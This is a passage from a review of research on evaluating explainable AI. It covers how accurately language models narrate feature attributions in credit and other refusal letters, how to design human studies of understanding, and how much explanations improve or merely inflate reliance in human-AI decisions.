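A model's reasoning text seems to help predict its other answers more than explanations written afterwards do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three small models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then asked a predictor how each model would answer a different question about the same passage. Reasoning text raised the predictor's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by 3 to 4. But one model's reasoning text also helped predict the other models' answers. Llama's raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama and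 by an average of 18 for the other two, so much of the benefit came from information about the passage. Karvonen and colleagues found that the causes of many behaviours in reasoning models were hard to predict even with the reasoning text visible.

### Checking an attribution put into words

A narrated attribution should be the easiest case, since the right answer is in the table. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave five language models the top three SHAP features for people who had received unfavourable predictions, 100 from each of four datasets. Another language model extracted the claims from each text, and the researchers compared them with the table. They counted how often the text was right about whether a feature had helped or hurt the person:

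| Language model | German credit data | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 71.2% |

In most of the errors, the language model presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal, because it sounded like one. In the German credit data, having no checking account could lower the predicted risk, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. The strongest models rarely made such errors, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong rank to 16% of the features in the same data. Ranking errors matter in a letter that must give the principal reasons.

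The errors also affected women more than men. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases. Women were more likely to have experience in that range, so the texts got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding the employee's sex from the language model doesn't fix this, because the experience figure triggers the error.

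Disclosing such attributes can cause other problems. GPT-4o mini told some students that their poor health could affect their results, although the scoring model had not used health and the prompt said so. A false statement like this would also be a legal problem in a US credit letter, because official guidance quoted by Shanklin and colleagues requires that the reasons "relate only to those factors actually scored".

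Careful prompting is not enough to prevent these errors. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a small language model only the top four factors behind a credit score and the direction of each, and it still reversed the directions of three in the case they audited. One case from a weak model is little evidence of how often this happens, but they are right to recommend checking the text after the model writes it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) automates this check by comparing each stated rank, direction and value with the SHAP table and sending corrections back to the language model.

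### When the checker misses the claims

Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, checked each claim in 51,200 reports that language models wrote to explain a scoring model's predictions. That model predicted whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Kamalov took people with complete records and hid up to four expensive test results before the language models wrote their reports. If a report claimed that a brain scan would not change the assessment, Kamalov checked this by restoring the hidden scan and rerunning the scoring model. A shift of at least 10 percentage points in the predicted probability counted as a change.

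Some errors were already in the attributions before any explanation was written. The attributions gave 12–23% of their total weight to tests whose results were missing, because the scoring model still receives a filled-in value as input for each missing result. The same could happen to a loan applicant if the lender fills in a missing income with an average.

Explanations written by three open-weight language models (which anyone can download and run) mentioned 48% of the missing tests when the prompt didn't list them, and 88% when it did. But only 27–41% of their claims about whether a missing test would matter were correct. Returning incorrect claims to the language model for revision raised the share of correct claims to 69%, and to 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

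Both figures make the method look better than it is. Across all the open-weight models' claims, the missing test made a difference only about a quarter of the time, so always answering "no" would have been right about 74% of the time. The checker also had the hidden results, which a real clinic would not have. A lender is in a better position because it can run its own model with lower utilisation and see the result.

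The checker also missed most claims about direction. In a sample of reports from the open-weight models, it found 120 claims about direction or ranking, while a language-model judge found 8,615. Revision therefore barely changed the accuracy of stated directions, which stayed at 86–88%. Claude Fable 5.1 annotated 50 reports and found a wrong direction or a misstated fact about the patient in 27 of them, while the automatic checker had flagged none. A physician confirmed all 50 annotations, although reviewing a model's annotations is a weaker check than making one's own. A lender has little reason to trust a checker that reports no errors until the lender has planted some and counted how many the checker catches.

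### Before a language model drafts a letter

Having staff read the drafts is unlikely to be enough. Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, had eight people rate 100 hate-speech classifications by the language model BERT. They saw either the label alone or an explanation by GPT, which had written it independently, from the label, or with SHAP scores for the words. Participants rated all three kinds of explanation as more trustworthy than the label alone, but they trusted wrong classifications 96–98% as much as right ones. Their ratings of faithfulness were also unrelated to the thesis's measure of it. This second result is weaker because the measure used words that human annotators had marked as grounds for the label, which may not be the words BERT relied on.

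Even a letter that matches the table can leave out something the applicant needs to know. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family refused public housing under two separate rules, one about assets and one about owning a home. Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit but did not mention the home. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home. A loan letter that mentioned only the delinquency would have the same fault.

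Arunkumar V had 20 language models explain refusals made under seven sets of rules, then checked whether any change to the facts an explanation cited could reverse the decision. For refusals with several reasons, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 23% to 99% depending on the model. Whether the cited reasons were true barely predicted which explanations passed. Language models acting as judges were also poor at telling which explanations passed when asked if the reasons were correct, but the strongest judge did this very well when asked if acting on the explanations would work. Asking the models to list every rule behind the refusal helped all those that had much room to improve.

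The lender should give a language model the actual reasons before it drafts a reply, because the model can't reliably work them out from the file and the decision. Gemma-4-31B passed 97% of the time when it was given the rules and 58% when it wasn't. The lender should then compare every factor, value and direction in the draft with the table, and run the scoring model on every change the draft suggests. A fixed template makes the comparison much easier and may work just as well. In Hong and Roth's experiment, a template that quoted the most influential sentence improved prediction by 10 to 17 points, while a language model's more fluent rewording of the same evidence improved it by about 2.

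If the language model also made the decision, there is no table to compare the letter with. The lender would have to rerun the case many times with each cited factor changed, and would still need to look for influences the letter omits. This is a good reason to leave the decision to a separate scoring model and use the language model only to write the letter.

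## Understanding: can people predict the model?

Tests of understanding need people, and they also need a definition of understanding that researchers can measure. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose defining it by what a person can do, such as predict a system's output or change it. Studies of explanations mostly measure four things:

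- **Predicting outputs.** The participant sees a new file and predicts whether the model will approve the loan. This is forward simulation.
- **Predicting the effect of a change.** The participant learns that one entry in a file has changed and predicts how the output will respond. This is counterfactual simulation.
- **Stating the rule.** The participant describes how the model decides.
- **Feeling that one understands.** The participant rates a statement such as "I understand how the model works". This is a self-report and doesn't test any ability.

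Any of these can occur without the others. The loan model's four factors allow 16 possible applicants, and with the cut-off at 6 the lender refuses only the three with both a short history and high utilisation, along with a delinquency, recent inquiries or both. Suppose someone who has watched many decisions concludes that the lender refuses anybody with at least three problems. This rule is wrong, but it gives the right decision for 14 of the 16 applicants. It is much worse at predicting how changes to an applicant affect the decision. For the applicant with all four problems, it implies that fixing only one would still lead to refusal, when fixing either the history or the utilisation would lead to approval.

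By contrast, an applicant who receives a counterfactual knows that lower utilisation would have led to approval, but can't predict what the lender will decide about anyone else. A third person might recite the correct formula but get the sums wrong. A fourth might read a fluent letter and feel sure they understand the decision, but be unable to do any of these things.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that people can replicate a process without understanding it. A clerk with the loan formula and a calculator could predict every decision without knowing what utilisation is. Buschmeier (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, similarly separates knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts the definition based on abilities and counts people as understanding something if they have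 at least one of those abilities. This definition is so broad that "participants understood the model" means little unless the researchers say which ability they tested.

### Designing a study

If the lender wants to know whether its notices teach people how its model decides, it has to train participants on some cases and test them on others. It can't include the notice in a file whose decision they are asked to predict, because only refused applicants get a notice, so seeing one would reveal the decision.

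In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) first showed participants images with a classifier's answers and heatmaps of the parts that mattered. They then tested the participants on new images without the answers or heatmaps. In the experiment with highlighted curves described earlier, Baer and colleagues withheld only the answers, and designed the highlighting so that it couldn't reveal them. Removing the explanation tests whether people have learned something about the model that they can apply to new cases, while keeping it tests whether they can use an explanation in front of them.

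The study also needs a group that sees decisions without explanations, because people can learn a lot from examples alone. When Colin and colleagues used photographs of leaves, participants without explanations correctly predicted 79% of the classifier's answers by the last session. Another group saw heatmaps from an algorithm that picks out eye-catching parts of an image without using the classifier. If heatmaps helped only by making people pay more attention, these would have helped too, but this group scored slightly below the group without explanations on two tasks and slightly above it on the third. In the lender's study, the earlier baseline of naming each applicant's most unusual factors would provide the same check. Each participant should be in only one group, since people improve with practice.

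Participants may also do well by relying on what they already know. Colin and colleagues used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. They chose images so that half of its answers were wrong, so anyone who answered by recognising the animals would score 50%. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, had participants diagnose imaginary aliens, about whom they had no prior knowledge. In the loan example, always answering "approved" would be right for 13 of the 16 possible applicants, so the test should contain equal numbers of approvals and refusals. It should also include surprising decisions, such as the approval of someone with a short history, a delinquency and several inquiries.

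Researchers should preregister the study, which means recording the hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting data. Otherwise they can choose whichever analysis gives the most attractive result. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where *δ* is the smallest difference in average accuracy worth detecting and *σ* is the standard deviation of people's scores. The two *z* values depend on the accepted risks of a false positive and of missing a real difference. Baer and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 0.173. For a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false positive and a 20% risk of a miss, the *z* values are 1.645 and 0.842, so 50 people per group are enough to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points. Detecting half that difference would take four times as many people. Asking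 each person more questions reduces the part of the variation that comes from luck, but not the real differences between people.

A non-significant result doesn't show that two groups perform equally well, since the study may have been too small. To show that any drop in performance is negligible, researchers can use a non-inferiority test. They first choose a margin, the smallest drop that would matter, then test the hypothesis that the true drop is at least that large. If they can reject it, any drop is too small to matter. Baer and colleagues set their margin at 10 percentage points, or two extra errors in 20 questions.

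### How correct does an explanation have to be?

Baer and colleagues recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and showed them wavy curves that a simulated AI had labelled Class A or Class B. Each curve was a random walk with either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) added at a random position. The random walk had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to find without the highlighting. The highlighting showed participants only where to look, and they had to work out for themselves that the class depended on whether the added bump was a peak or a valley.

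The researchers varied how correct the highlighting was by sliding it sideways, so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the region it should have covered. Each participant saw only one of these levels. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and 20 test predictions without it, then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of highlighting | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
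|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct, and significantly lower at 70% than at 85%. Baer and colleagues didn't correct for making five comparisons, but these three results would remain significant under Holm's correction.

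The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. The researchers could neither establish that there was a drop (*p* = .059) nor rule out one of 10 points or more (*p* = .206). Scores varied more than they had planned for, and with the standard deviations they found, reliably detecting a 6.6-point drop would take about 125 people per group. This is unfortunate because developers of explanation methods most need to know whether a slightly better explanation helps anyone.

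The study ruled out a 10-point drop in people's accuracy between the 70% and 55% conditions. Baer and colleagues take the results as a sign of a threshold, somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make no difference, but the results fit a steady decline that stops at chance about as well. People at 70% were already close to guessing, so a further drop of 10 points would have put them at 44%, which is worse than a coin toss and would be likely only if the highlighting actively misled them.

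Scores were also more divided than the averages suggest. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test questions right, which someone guessing would do about 0.6% of the time. Many of the others scored near 50%. When the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct highlighting therefore seems to have meant that fewer people worked out how to predict the AI, rather than that everyone did slightly worse.

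Even with fully correct highlighting, only 14 of 51 people named peaks and valleys as the pattern. Twelve of them were among the 23 accurate predictors. Of the other 11 accurate predictors, nine described a wrong pattern, such as the overall trend, and two described none. These 11 may have learned to respond to the right shape without being able to describe it. When the highlighting was 85% correct, 17 people named the pattern, but only eight of them reached 16 correct answers. Some of this mismatch is probably noise, since a passing mention of "peaks" could count as a correct description.

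Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting, not the curve underneath. They may have struggled to work out what the highlighting was for. A refused applicant could have the same difficulty with a notice that reads only "length of residence".

### Feeling of understanding

Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate the explanations. With fully correct highlighting, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. When the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct, hardly anyone could predict the AI, but 40% and 37% still agreed, respectively.

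The five ratings, on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness, correlated strongly with one another (.65 to .83). Their correlations with accuracy were between .28 and .43 when the highlighting was fully correct, and mostly near zero otherwise. The correlations at 70% and 55% are not very informative because there was little real difference in skill between participants. If everyone had guessed on 20 questions, the standard deviation of accuracy would have been about .11, and the actual figures were .13 or less. The result at 85% is more troubling because some people in that group did predict well, yet most of the ratings did not distinguish them from the others.

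Within the fully correct group, self-ratings correlated with accuracy only among people who scored at least 80%, and even then only weakly. This finding is only suggestive, because the comparison splits an already small group by its members' scores. If the pattern holds up, self-ratings are least useful for identifying readers who have misunderstood.

Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend measuring both perceived and actual understanding and checking whether they match (*Explainability in Focus*, a report from a 2025 research seminar). They also suggest asking people how confident they are in each answer. If a lender asked applicants only whether its letter was clear, it would learn whether they felt they understood it. That matters for complaints, but it doesn't show whether they could predict the model's decisions.

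### What an artificial task can and cannot show

Baer and colleagues varied how correct an explanation was without changing its appearance, and they randomly assigned people to one of four levels of correctness. The differences between the groups are therefore good evidence that correctness affects how well people predict the model in this task. A comparison of existing explanation methods could not provide that evidence.

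But the percentages don't transfer to other settings. "85% correct" describes the overlap between a highlighted region and a known target, and nobody knows what level of comprehensiveness or infidelity would correspond to it for a loan notice. The only error in the explanations was a sideways shift of the highlighting, while a real attribution can name a factor that had no effect or get the direction of an effect wrong. The simulated AI never made mistakes, so the study didn't test faithful explanations of a foolish rule. Every group had highlighting, so the results don't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

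Baer and colleagues argue that explanations that don't help people predict a model in a simple, controlled task are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This seems too strong, because they deliberately removed the background knowledge that people normally use to make sense of an explanation. A loan applicant who reads "missed payment" already knows what it is and probably why a lender would care. Such knowledge can also mislead people, for example if the applicant assumes that every lender treats missed payments alike.

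### Predicting the effect of a change

Nofshin and colleagues tested forward and counterfactual simulation with the same kind of explanation, a list of feature weights. In the counterfactual task, participants saw an alien patient's measurements and decided whether its medical risk score had gone up or down after one measurement changed. The correct answer depends on whether

$$f(x + \Delta) \ge f(x)$$

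where *f* is the model, *x* the original measurements and *Δ* the change. The risk score followed a general trend with small ups and downs along the way.

Some participants received weights that described the model very accurately near the patient's measurements. Others received weights that ignored small ups and downs and followed the general trend, so that similar patients got similar explanations. In simulations run beforehand, the trend-following weights were better for predicting changes, because a change large enough to matter moves the patient past the nearest small fluctuation. The locally accurate weights were better for predicting outputs and for detecting whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait. An applicant who asks what would happen if they paid off half their debt also needs the general trend, because weights that are accurate only near their current position could get the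 direction of the effect wrong.

The evidence from people is more limited. Of the 287 people recruited, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left a median of 10 per group. The simulations had predicted 17 differences between explanations, and seven appeared when all participants were included. Thirteen appeared among the top-scoring half of each group, but selecting people by score makes the explanations look more dependable than they would be for an ordinary reader. The study gives stronger support for testing each ability separately than for any ranking of explanations.

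### Tests of real explanation methods

Earlier studies checked whether the more faithful existing methods helped people more. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and tested six kinds of heatmap on three tasks. They divided the accuracy of people trained with explanations by that of people trained without them, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

The best heatmap for huskies and wolves scored 1.34. By the last session, people trained with it predicted 84% of the classifier's answers, compared with 63% for people trained without explanations. For leaves, the best score was 1.13. In the third task, where the classifier often confused two species of fox, no method helped significantly.

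Faithfulness, measured with deletion curves, did not predict which methods helped. On the two tasks where heatmaps were useful, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. A good deletion score therefore can't replace a test with people. These results don't show that faithfulness does harm, because there were only six methods and they also differed in how cluttered their heatmaps looked.

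Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of the image the classifier used but not what it detected there. Knowing that the ears mattered doesn't help much if both species have similar ears. Across three tasks, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, but with so few tasks this is closer to a hypothesis than a result. The same limitation would also help explain why so many people failed in the experiment with curves even though the highlighting was perfectly correct.

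*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) is often cited for a similar finding. It reports correlations between −0.12 and 0.22 between automatic scores for heatmaps and people's accuracy. But participants judged whether a classifier's label was right, which tests their decisions rather than their ability to predict the model. The automatic scores measured whether a heatmap covered the object in the photograph, so a faithful heatmap would score badly if the classifier relied on the background. The study is good evidence against using those scores as a stand-in for usefulness, but it provides little evidence about faithfulness.

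### Trust and preference

People may trust or like an explanation for reasons unrelated to whether they understand the model. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend various image classifiers. Each explanation highlighted part of an image and came with a very high or very low score for its faithfulness. The highlighted part either matched what an expert would look at or did not.

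Laypeople's trust tended to follow the faithfulness score, while experts' trust followed agreement with their own knowledge. The doctors were the experts on chest X-rays, but they were the laypeople when the task was telling male from female butterflies, a skill the researchers had taught only to the students. So the difference seems to come from knowing the subject rather than from being a doctor. All the experts' results were statistically significant, but not all the laypeople's were.

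The laypeople's apparent good judgement depended on seeing a score for how faithful each explanation was, which applicants don't get. The finding about experts is more worrying for a lender, because an experienced loan officer may accept an explanation that fits the usual reasons for default and reject an accurate one that reveals a strange rule.

The largest collection of ratings is in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, by Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues. Twenty-four people gave about 633,000 ratings to explanations of image classifiers, answering questions such as whether an explanation matched how they would explain the image. They generally preferred heatmaps to explanations that listed concepts. The questions measured plausibility and perceived clarity, but participants did not have to predict what a classifier would do.

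Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a model to imitate these ratings, which would make new explanations easier to score. Its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with people's answers on whether an explanation matched their own, but only about 0.2 on whether it was easy to understand. They also tried adjusting heatmaps to raise the model's scores. When they optimised for predicted preference alone, faithfulness correlation fell from 0.098 to 0.033 for one image and barely changed for another. Two images are too few to show how often this happens, but Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that optimising only for preference neglects what the classifier does.

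### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

The 0.7% that Suh and colleagues reported is probably too low, because their keyword filter covered only titles and abstracts. An earlier survey they cite found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had tested explanations on users. Given that result and the 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted, 10–20% is a more realistic estimate for leading conferences.

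Suh and colleagues read 237 relevant papers that mentioned human testing or feedback in the title or abstract, and 109 of them contained no experiment with people. Some of their authors argued that the method was explainable by design, and others compared its output with labels that people had written earlier. Among the 128 papers with a human study, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. In many, participants answered little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable.

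## Usefulness to decision-makers

An explanation is useful to a loan officer if it leads to better decisions, such as fewer loans that default and fewer refusals of people who would have repaid. An explanation can increase the officer's trust, satisfaction and reliance without improving those decisions. Trust and satisfaction are attitudes, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how often the officer follows the model's recommendation.

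An explanation can raise people's trust in an AI while making their decisions worse. In an experiment on choosing healthier ingredients, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people who trusted the AI more did worse on the questions it got wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and warned that people may trust a system simply because it agrees with them.

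A lender should want appropriate reliance, which means following the model's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

### More reliance, same accuracy

Suppose an officer reviews 100 applications and the model's recommendation is right for 80 of them. (These figures are invented.)

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
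|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 64 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| All recommendations followed (of 100) | 72 | 84 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 64 + 12 = 76 | 70 + 6 = 76 |

The explanations raise the officer's reliance on the recommendations from 72% to 84%, but accuracy stays at 76% because the officer accepts six more wrong recommendations along with six more right ones. The officer also becomes worse at telling good advice from bad, following 87.5% of the right recommendations, up from 80%, and 70% of the wrong ones, up from 40%.

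For a choice between two options, let *q* be the share of recommendations that are right. If an explanation raises the share of right recommendations that people follow by *Δ*<sub>right</sub>, and the share of wrong ones by *Δ*<sub>wrong</sub>, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = q\,\Delta_{\text{right}} - (1-q)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

If both shares rise by the same amount *Δ*, accuracy changes by (2*q* − 1)*Δ*, so it rises whenever the model is right more than half the time. With *q* at 0.8, an explanation that raised both shares by 10 points would raise accuracy by 6 points. An officer who agreed with everything would be right 80% of the time, which is more than 76%. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't prove that anyone used the explanation to judge the advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, raise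 this problem about studies in which the AI is much more accurate than people, and note that recent studies use tasks where the two are about equally accurate.

People can agree with a model's advice without relying on it, as when an officer would have approved the applicant anyway. Many recent studies therefore ask people to decide before they see the advice and again afterwards. Researchers can then measure relative AI reliance (how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's right one) and relative self-reliance (how often people who start with a right answer keep it when the AI is wrong). Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used this two-step design. But having people decide first is also a proposed remedy for over-reliance, so these studies may underestimate how much people over-rely when they see the advice straight away.

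### Three values of an explanation

A behavioural result is easier to interpret if we know how much improvement was possible. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, provide a way to calculate this. They describe a decision by its possible actions *a*, the unknown state of the world *s* (whether the applicant would repay), and a utility *u*(*a*, *s*) that scores each combination. They then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how often each piece of information goes with each state. On seeing information *V*, this reasoner updates its beliefs and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Its average score is

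$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

With no information about the individual case, the best it can do is *R*<sub>∅</sub>, the score for always taking whichever action is best on average. If *X* is everything in the application, the three values are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{theoretical value} &= R_X - R_\varnothing\\
\text{human-complementary value} &= R_X - R_{A^H}\\
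\text{behavioural value} &= B - B_{\neg E}
\end{aligned}$$

*A<sup>H</sup>* stands for the decisions people make without the explanation, so *R*<sub>*A<sup>H</sup>*</sub> is the score an ideal reasoner could get by seeing only those decisions. *B* and *B*<sub>¬*E*</sub> are people's actual average scores with and without the explanation.

Suppose each of the officer's decisions scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 70 of the 100 applicants would repay, approving everyone scores an average of 0.70. If perfect use of the files would score 0.85, the theoretical value is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. The officer scores 0.76 without explanations, and an ideal reasoner who saw only the officer's decisions could do no better than copy them, so the human-complementary value is 0.85 − 0.76 = 0.09. The officer also scores 0.76 with explanations, so the explanations' behavioural value is 0, even though improvement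 was possible.

The theoretical value depends on the task, not the explanation, so a lender can estimate it before designing one. If even the best use of the files would barely improve on approving everyone, no explanation of them will help much. Guo, Ustun and Hullman also suggest first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss.

*R<sub>X</sub>* is hard to estimate. With images or long texts, every case is unique, so an ideal reasoner fitted to the data could memorise the answers and appear perfect. Grouping similar cases and checking the result on data held back from the fitting avoids this, but the estimate then depends partly on the grouping.

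### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing from an explanation

The framework has a surprising consequence. An ideal reasoner who has the features *X* and the model's prediction *Ŷ* gains nothing from an explanation *Z*. The proof takes four steps:

1. The explanation method computes *Z* from *X* and *Ŷ*.
2. Once *X* and *Ŷ* are known, *Z* is therefore fixed, and it would be the same whether or not the applicant would repay.
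3. By Bayes' rule, seeing *Z* leaves beliefs about repayment unchanged: *p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*).
4. The same beliefs lead to the same action, so the expected score is the same.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman derive this from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal can't make it more valuable for any decision. The random noise that LIME adds doesn't help either, because it is unrelated to repayment. By the same argument, the prediction is worthless to an ideal reasoner who has all the model's inputs.

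No loan officer is such a reasoner. The model is valuable because it has found patterns the officer doesn't know in thousands of past loans. The proof also assumes that the officer can see everything the model used. If the model used a credit record the officer hasn't seen, an explanation that mentions a missed payment gives the officer new information.

When the officer has the whole file, though, an explanation can help only by making up for a limitation in how the officer uses the file. For example, the officer may not take in everything in a long file. A short list of factors is easier to use, and might lead the officer to check the utilisation entry and notice that it is wrong.

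The officer may instead have sound beliefs but choose badly under time pressure. An explanation might then help the officer judge whether this recommendation is right, for instance by checking whether the listed factors usually matter. That check could backfire, since the experts in Han and colleagues' study tended to trust explanations that agreed with what they already knew.

Someone who knows nothing about borrowers or the model's accuracy has no basis for judging the recommendation or the explanation. An explanation can help them only if it directly conveys something about the outcome, such as how likely the recommendation is to be right.

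### Random highlighting also helped

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the framework to data from two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the other, they judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. The behavioural values are changes in accuracy, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points:

| Task | Explanation | Behavioural value | 95% interval |
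|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | LIME heatmap of important words | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Deceptive reviews | Two similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Deceptive reviews | Heatmap of random words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Sentiment, books | Four kinds | 0.00 to 0.01 | All include 0 |
| Sentiment, beer | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 | One entirely below 0 |

(The original highlights were not in the dataset, so the researchers recreated them. The main text describes the heatmaps as LIME, but the appendix describes taking the words with the largest weights in a linear classifier. This affects their estimates of how much information the heatmaps contained, but not the measured effect on people.)

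Highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, so most of the real heatmap's benefit may not have come from what it showed about the model. The intervals overlap a good deal, and the analysis doesn't test whether the real heatmap was better than random highlighting. Any highlighting may make people read more carefully. It may also make the AI look more credible, so people follow it more often, which raises accuracy if the AI is better at the task than they are. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these effects. A lender that compared officers with and without explanations could easily attribute a gain to its explanation method when meaningless explanations would have produced the same gain.

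People also had more to gain in the deception task than in the sentiment tasks. In the deception task, their own decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value. In the sentiment tasks, the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's decisions didn't already reflect. Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that their framework would have predicted the disappointing sentiment results. This is plausible, but they made the prediction after seeing the results, and knowing that people could do better doesn't show what would help them. In the deception task, most of the possible improvement remained even when people saw the real heatmap.

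### Averages over many studies

Two experiments are a small sample, but larger collections of studies show similar results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies measured how often people chose the right answer. The results are standardised differences, meaning the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

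People who had AI advice with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no support (4,589 participants, 95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). They performed only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the same kind of advice without explanations (7,706 participants, interval 0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, these effects are about 8 points and 1.4 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice, so a study that compares explained advice with no advice provides very little evidence about the effect of explanations.

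Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting:

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding explanations to advice |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant (interval −0.01 to 0.15). Only four studies were rated high-risk, and the ratings involve judgement. For example, Haag rated studies as low-risk if their only fault was lacking a published analysis plan. The pattern also did not appear in the comparison with no support. Still, the better studies give little reason to expect more than a very small average benefit.

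The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effects were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, with wide intervals for the last two. Counterfactuals may still be useful to a refused applicant, who has a different task from the officer.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers to test whether people with AI do better than either the people or the AI alone. (Guo, Ustun and Hullman mistakenly describe these as 370 studies.) People with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than the better of the two (effect size -0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result.

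Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an earlier set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the advice. If so, a lender whose officers are worse than its model at predicting default shouldn't expect explanations to make them good at judging when the model is wrong.

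### Persuasive explanations from language models

Most of the studies in these collections used feature attributions or similar cases as explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fluent arguments written by a language model do any better. GPT-4o predicted whether students would pass a class, or whether people's incomes were above a threshold, and was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. The 320 participants each made 20 decisions and saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with an explanation written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

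The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, but people relied on the AI significantly more with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. Reliance rose about as much for wrong predictions as for right ones, and sometimes more, so people became worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down considerably, and they raised reliance less than the neutral ones did, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

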